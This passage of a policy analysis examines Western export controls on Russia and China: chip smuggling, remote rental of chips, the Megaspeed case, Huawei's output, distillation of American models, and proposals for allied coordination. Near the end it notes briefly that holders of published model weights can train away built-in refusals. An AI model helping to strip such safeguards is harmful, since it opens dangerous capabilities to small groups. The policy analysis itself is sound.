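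Ukrainian specialists examined the electronics in Russian missiles and drones, and the partners used such findings to draw up the Common High-Priority List. By February 2024 it contained 50 customs codes in four tiers, from integrated circuits in the top tier to computer-controlled machine tools in the lowest. Customs codes are less precise than the technical thresholds of a control list, but they appear on shipping documents, so a bank or customs officer in Kazakhstan can check them without knowing a chip's speed.

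The Kyiv School of Economics found that Russia's imports of high-priority goods in the first ten months of 2023 were worth only about 10% less than before the sanctions. Traders in China, Hong Kong, Turkey and the United Arab Emirates had replaced direct suppliers, and they often sold goods from Western brands.

Prices show a larger effect. Researchers at the Bank of Finland found that between 2021 and 2024 the average price of controlled goods that China sold to Russia rose by 87%, compared with 9% for other buyers. At those prices, a Russian factory with an unchanged budget could buy little more than half as much as in 2021. The value of imports therefore understates the fall in quantity, though the two studies cover different periods and the price study covers only Chinese sales. Because weapons have priority in Russia's budget, the state could pay the higher prices for them more easily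 than civilian industry could pay for its own goods.

American, British and EU officials responded to the rerouting with some joint enforcement, including trips together to countries that traders were using for resale. Since March 2024, the EU has required exporters of certain goods to ban resale to Russia in many of their contracts. In December 2023, the United States threatened to sanction foreign banks that helped supply Russia's arms industry, and Chinese banks then delayed or refused many Russian payments. The EU had no comparable threat, because access to dollars matters far more to most banks than access to the European market.

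SIPRI reports that efforts to align Western arms embargoes on Russia became less coordinated during 2025 because US policy changed, while the EU expanded its own embargo. This finding concerns arms embargoes more than dual-use goods. US dual-use controls remain in force until BIS changes them, so the US and EU control lists could still be similar in 2026 even if the partners no longer added the same companies or pursued the same smugglers.

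Conditions for coordination were also unusually favourable in 2022. Europeans saw a war on their border, and Russia was a much smaller buyer of their advanced technology than China is. Even so, the controls delayed Russian weapons production and raised its costs but did not stop it.

### How many AI chips reach China

Chinese companies can get access to restricted AI chips by smuggling them in or by renting computing power in another country. Smuggled sales go unreported, so researchers estimate the total from known cases or look for gaps in trade statistics.

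CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, extrapolated from known cases to estimate that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips entered China illegally in 2024, with a median of about 140,000. At that median, smuggled chips supplied about 10% of China's computing power for training AI models, with a range of 1% to 40% across the estimates.

A later estimate, published by the research group Epoch AI in April 2026, starts from a database of allegations from 2024 and 2025 and adjusts for false reports and missed cases. Epoch AI also made a separate estimate from the number of known sellers and the size of their deals, and the two substantially overlap. The allegations alone add up to almost 300,000 H100 equivalents (the computing power of that many Nvidia H100 chips), a quarter of what China is thought to have imported legally or made itself.

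Trade statistics also suggest large-scale smuggling. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China, according to Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*. In *No Red Flags*, Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) find at least $11 billion of suspicious trade in 2026. The trade codes also cover ordinary servers that need no licence, but they calculate an average price of $350,000 to $450,000 per unit, which only AI servers would command. Their firm, SemiAnalysis, sells data on this market. Countries' trade statistics rarely match exactly, so the gaps are better evidence that large-scale smuggling occurs than of its size.

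Renting chips remotely was a separate problem, and it was largely legal until November 2026. In *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, Grunewald (2026) estimates that smuggled and remotely accessed chips together probably make up almost half of China's AI computing power. If that is right, stopping every smuggled chip would still have missed a large part of the supply.

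### The Megaspeed case

Megaspeed, a Singaporean company, bought at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia servers to rent to Alibaba and other Chinese companies, according to Grunewald. In June 2025 a US Commerce Department official and the Singaporean police questioned its chair about whether chips declared for Malaysia had gone to China. Nvidia says that by that summer it had put Megaspeed on a list of companies it would not deal with. But shipping records show that Megaspeed received more than $800 million of technology containing Nvidia chips over the following eight months, according to The Business Times' *Nvidia ignored warning signs as Chinese chip smuggling fears rose* (2026), which carries New York Times reporting.

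These shipments do not prove that the chips entered China. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, says the company complied with export controls, and a Justice Department official said the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by Nvidia. Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes* reports that Megaspeed has announced an audit to account for its restricted chips, and that a Chinese national faces charges over 917 smuggled servers.

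In the Megaspeed case, Singapore did what Washington usually asks of allies, and the delay in enforcement was on the American side. Singapore held the chair's passport for eight months and asked the United States for help but received little, according to sources cited in CBS News' *Singapore held Alice Huang's passport for months, but got little help*. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, a December 2026 analysis, cites reports that the Commerce Department delayed listing Megaspeed for months and paused its own investigation after Nvidia's top lawyer contacted BIS. The department added Megaspeed and six other companies from the region to the Entity List on 23 November, after the press had exposed the case.

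On 24 November, Singapore's prime minister confirmed that his country was working with the United States on a mechanism to help enforce the chip controls, according to CNA's *Nvidia chip investigations* (2026). A German or Dutch customs office that stopped a suspicious shipment would need a similar arrangement, including a named American contact and a deadline for an answer.

The remote-access rule closes part of the rental gap. It requires a licence once a data centre supplies Chinese companies with more than 12 million units of processing performance, roughly 760 H100s. Existing suppliers have 90 days to obtain one. BIS will also watch for countries that tolerate evasion and may respond with import restrictions or new licence requirements, so a partner that enforces the rule badly could face these measures.

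### Whether the controls have slowed China's industry

The clearest evidence that coordinated controls work is the limited output of Huawei, China's main designer of AI chips. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) estimates that Huawei will produce about one twenty-fifth as much computing power as Nvidia. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* puts Huawei's output at under 4% of Nvidia's in 2026, and perhaps 1% by 2028 if it cannot buy foreign memory. Huawei depends on SMIC's factories, which cannot advance beyond seven nanometres because of American and allied controls on equipment, according to CFR's *China's AI Chip Deficit*. Dutch and Japanese restrictions therefore contribute directly to Huawei's low output.

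The shortage is evident at one of China's largest data centres, a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) studied the site using satellite images and public documents. They estimate that it has about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, and expect it to stay far behind until at least 2028. China has plenty of electricity, so that is not the obstacle.

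However, one site cannot represent a country. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that Chinese companies have access to about 2.8 million H100 equivalents, including rented and smuggled chips, out of roughly 20 million that the leading designers have sold. That is 14%, twice the Horinger figure. The 90% range of 1.8 to 4.8 million corresponds to a share of 9% to 24%.

American policy could also undo some of the effect. IFP's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) calculates that the January 2026 rule on the H200 could allow sales of up to one million chips to China. Since an H200 computes about as fast as an H100, selling that many would add more than three times as much computing power as all the smuggling alleged in Epoch AI's database.

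Rhodium Group compares two possible American policies by the ratio of computing power installed in the United States to that available to Chinese firms. If Washington enforced its controls strictly and withdrew the H200 licences, the ratio would double in 2027, from 6 to 12. By 2030 it could be between 5 and 17, depending on how quickly China expanded its own chip production. That expansion depends heavily on foreign chipmaking machines. On this forecast, the machines that the Dutch and Japanese governments license now may matter more in 2030 than what BIS does about Nvidia.

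Nobody can observe how China would have developed without the controls. Calcara and Meyers warn that nobody can tell whether the controls held China back more than they spurred it to develop its own technology. The figures show a large gap, and the controls are a plausible cause. The figures are weaker evidence that the controls produced the whole gap, since Nvidia was far ahead of Huawei before the controls began.

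### Distillation and the gap between models

China's models are much closer to the American frontier than its chips are. Chinese developers have so far stayed within months of the frontier with access to perhaps a seventh of the computing power that the leading chip designers have sold. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, says the lag could be up to nine months as export controls and a crackdown on distillation take effect.

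Copying by distillation is one explanation. On 8 September 2026, three US security agencies issued an advisory accusing six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an "industrial" scale. The practice is common and not in itself illegal, though OpenAI and Anthropic restrict it in their terms of service.

An American official told Reuters that Washington sees distillation as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, but two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. In talks in July, Chinese officials reportedly defended distillation as a standard technique.

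The public evidence does not settle the dispute. If American companies block the accounts used for distillation and Chinese progress then slows, the official's view will look stronger, but the remote-access rule took effect at almost the same time and could also explain the slowdown. The answer matters for European policy because, if distillation is the main cause of Chinese progress, account checks by a few American companies would do more to preserve the lead than a ban on Dutch machines. Blocking accounts will achieve little if skilled engineers and rented chips explain most of the progress.

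### Whether the controls keep dangerous capabilities from small groups

A control can slow a state's industry without stopping a small group from making a weapon. The estimates of chips and data centres measure the effect on states, and there are no comparable figures for small groups. Few groups have tried to make biological or chemical weapons, and fewer have succeeded, so the rarity of attacks could be due to export controls, policing, the difficulty of the work or a lack of interest.

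The Australia Group is the best reason to think that controls help. Its members make a buyer explain why it wants a fermenter or a precursor, and a refusal in one country alerts the others. This makes purchases slower and easier to detect. But most participants in the AI laboratory trial failed at the central tasks even with equipment provided, so a lack of skill may limit beginners as much as the controls do.

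A government can restrict access to a closed AI model such as Mythos 5, and can in principle delay the publication of a model's weights, but export controls cannot recover copies that have already been published. Anyone who has a copy can also train away many of the model's built-in refusals.

Controlling closed models therefore delays access to a dangerous capability only until somebody publishes a model that has it. If Chinese developers who release their weights are at most nine months behind, the delay may be shorter than a year. That is long enough to repair a lot of software, but not to prepare for many new pathogens.

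Chip controls could lengthen the delay by slowing those developers. This is the best argument for linking the controls on China to misuse, but it holds only if other developers don't publish equally capable models first. A small group can download American open models as easily as Chinese ones, and the White House's AI plan encourages American companies to release them. The House committee chairs also want more American open models to compete with China's.

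Governments that want to limit misuse would therefore gain more from agreeing on which tests developers must run before publishing a model's weights. The EU's code for general-purpose models already includes such tests. To coordinate with the EU, the United States would have to require them too, which President Trump's executive order deliberately does not.

### A transatlantic working group on frontier AI

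The German Marshall Fund proposes a transatlantic working group to settle disputes over AI export controls before they cause a public conflict. It would build on the cybersecurity recognition agreement that the EU and the United States promised to pursue in their 2025 trade framework. The heads of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI went further at a G7 summit in France, calling for a US-led coalition with binding rules on frontier AI, including chip exports and access to models.

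Officials could start meeting without any new law. They would need an arrangement for handling classified information, and the member states would have to attend alongside the Commission, because member states license exports and run the intelligence services. The group could have helped in June only if Washington had also promised advance notice. The Commerce Department had not held an interagency review before it restricted Anthropic's models, so even a standing group might have learned of the order from the press.

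The White House would probably resist a duty to give notice, because it values being able to act quickly by sending letters to companies. Some member states would object to a larger role for the Commission. The proposal is still the least demanding of those on offer, and a modest version could begin with the joint risk assessments that Calcara and Meyers recommend, which would cover how China might retaliate. They suggest starting with older types of chip, where both partners want to stop subsidised Chinese companies from driving out other suppliers.

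### Compensation for uneven costs

In *Washington needs allies to make AI export controls work*, Park (2026) argues that the United States must acknowledge and offset the uneven costs its controls impose on allied economies. Japan restricted exports of chipmaking equipment in 2023 despite fears in Tokyo that this would provoke Beijing and hurt companies that rely on Chinese customers. An ally is more likely to keep such a policy for years if it does not bear the losses alone.

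Morningstar estimated that new American restrictions could lose ASML €5–7 billion of sales. If ASML had earned about half of that after production costs, full compensation for the direct loss would be around €3 billion a year. ASML would need much less if it could sell the machines to other customers. Losses from retaliation would be harder to cover, because China might cut off magnets to a German car factory that had no part in the decision.

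Congress would have to appropriate money for payments, and many members would object to paying a Dutch company when Applied Materials was also losing Chinese sales. The EU could examine an American payment to ASML under its foreign-subsidy rules, and a Dutch payment would need approval under its state-aid rules. Washington could instead offer lower tariffs or guaranteed chip supplies. These would avoid a subsidy, but a later president could easily withdraw them. Compensation would also not resolve the sovereignty objection, since a government could still resent having had no say even if its losses were covered.

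### A smaller regime of supplier states

The most ambitious proposals would bring together the countries that make the technology. Rogowsky calls for a "Tech Control Alliance" with common lists, shared licence data and joint diplomacy towards other countries. Calcara and Meyers describe a club of the EU, the United States and possibly Taiwan, Japan and South Korea, whose members would share the burdens and stop using controls as bargaining tools against one another. They consider such a club unrealistic in the short term.

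Part of such a regime already exists. The Netherlands, France, Spain, Italy and Britain adopted national controls on emerging technologies, as Mondaq's *EU Updates Dual-Use Export Control List* describes. BIS introduced similar controls in September 2024 and waived individual licences for exports to countries with equivalent controls. Governments had discussed the technical thresholds in Wassenaar, so they could match their lists without a new treaty or Russia's consent.

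An informal group could continue this way, with BIS and the Dutch government using the powers they already have. Adding the new items to the EU's common list would be harder, because Parliament and the Council might have to change the regulation if only a few member states had joined the group. Sharing licence data would also require agreements to protect companies' secrets.

Smaller member states would dislike a group that admitted the Netherlands and Germany but left them out, and China would object to Taiwan's membership. The White House would also resist, because it would have to consult the other members before giving up a shared control in exchange for Chinese minerals. That restriction on Washington would be one of the main reasons for suppliers such as the Netherlands to join.
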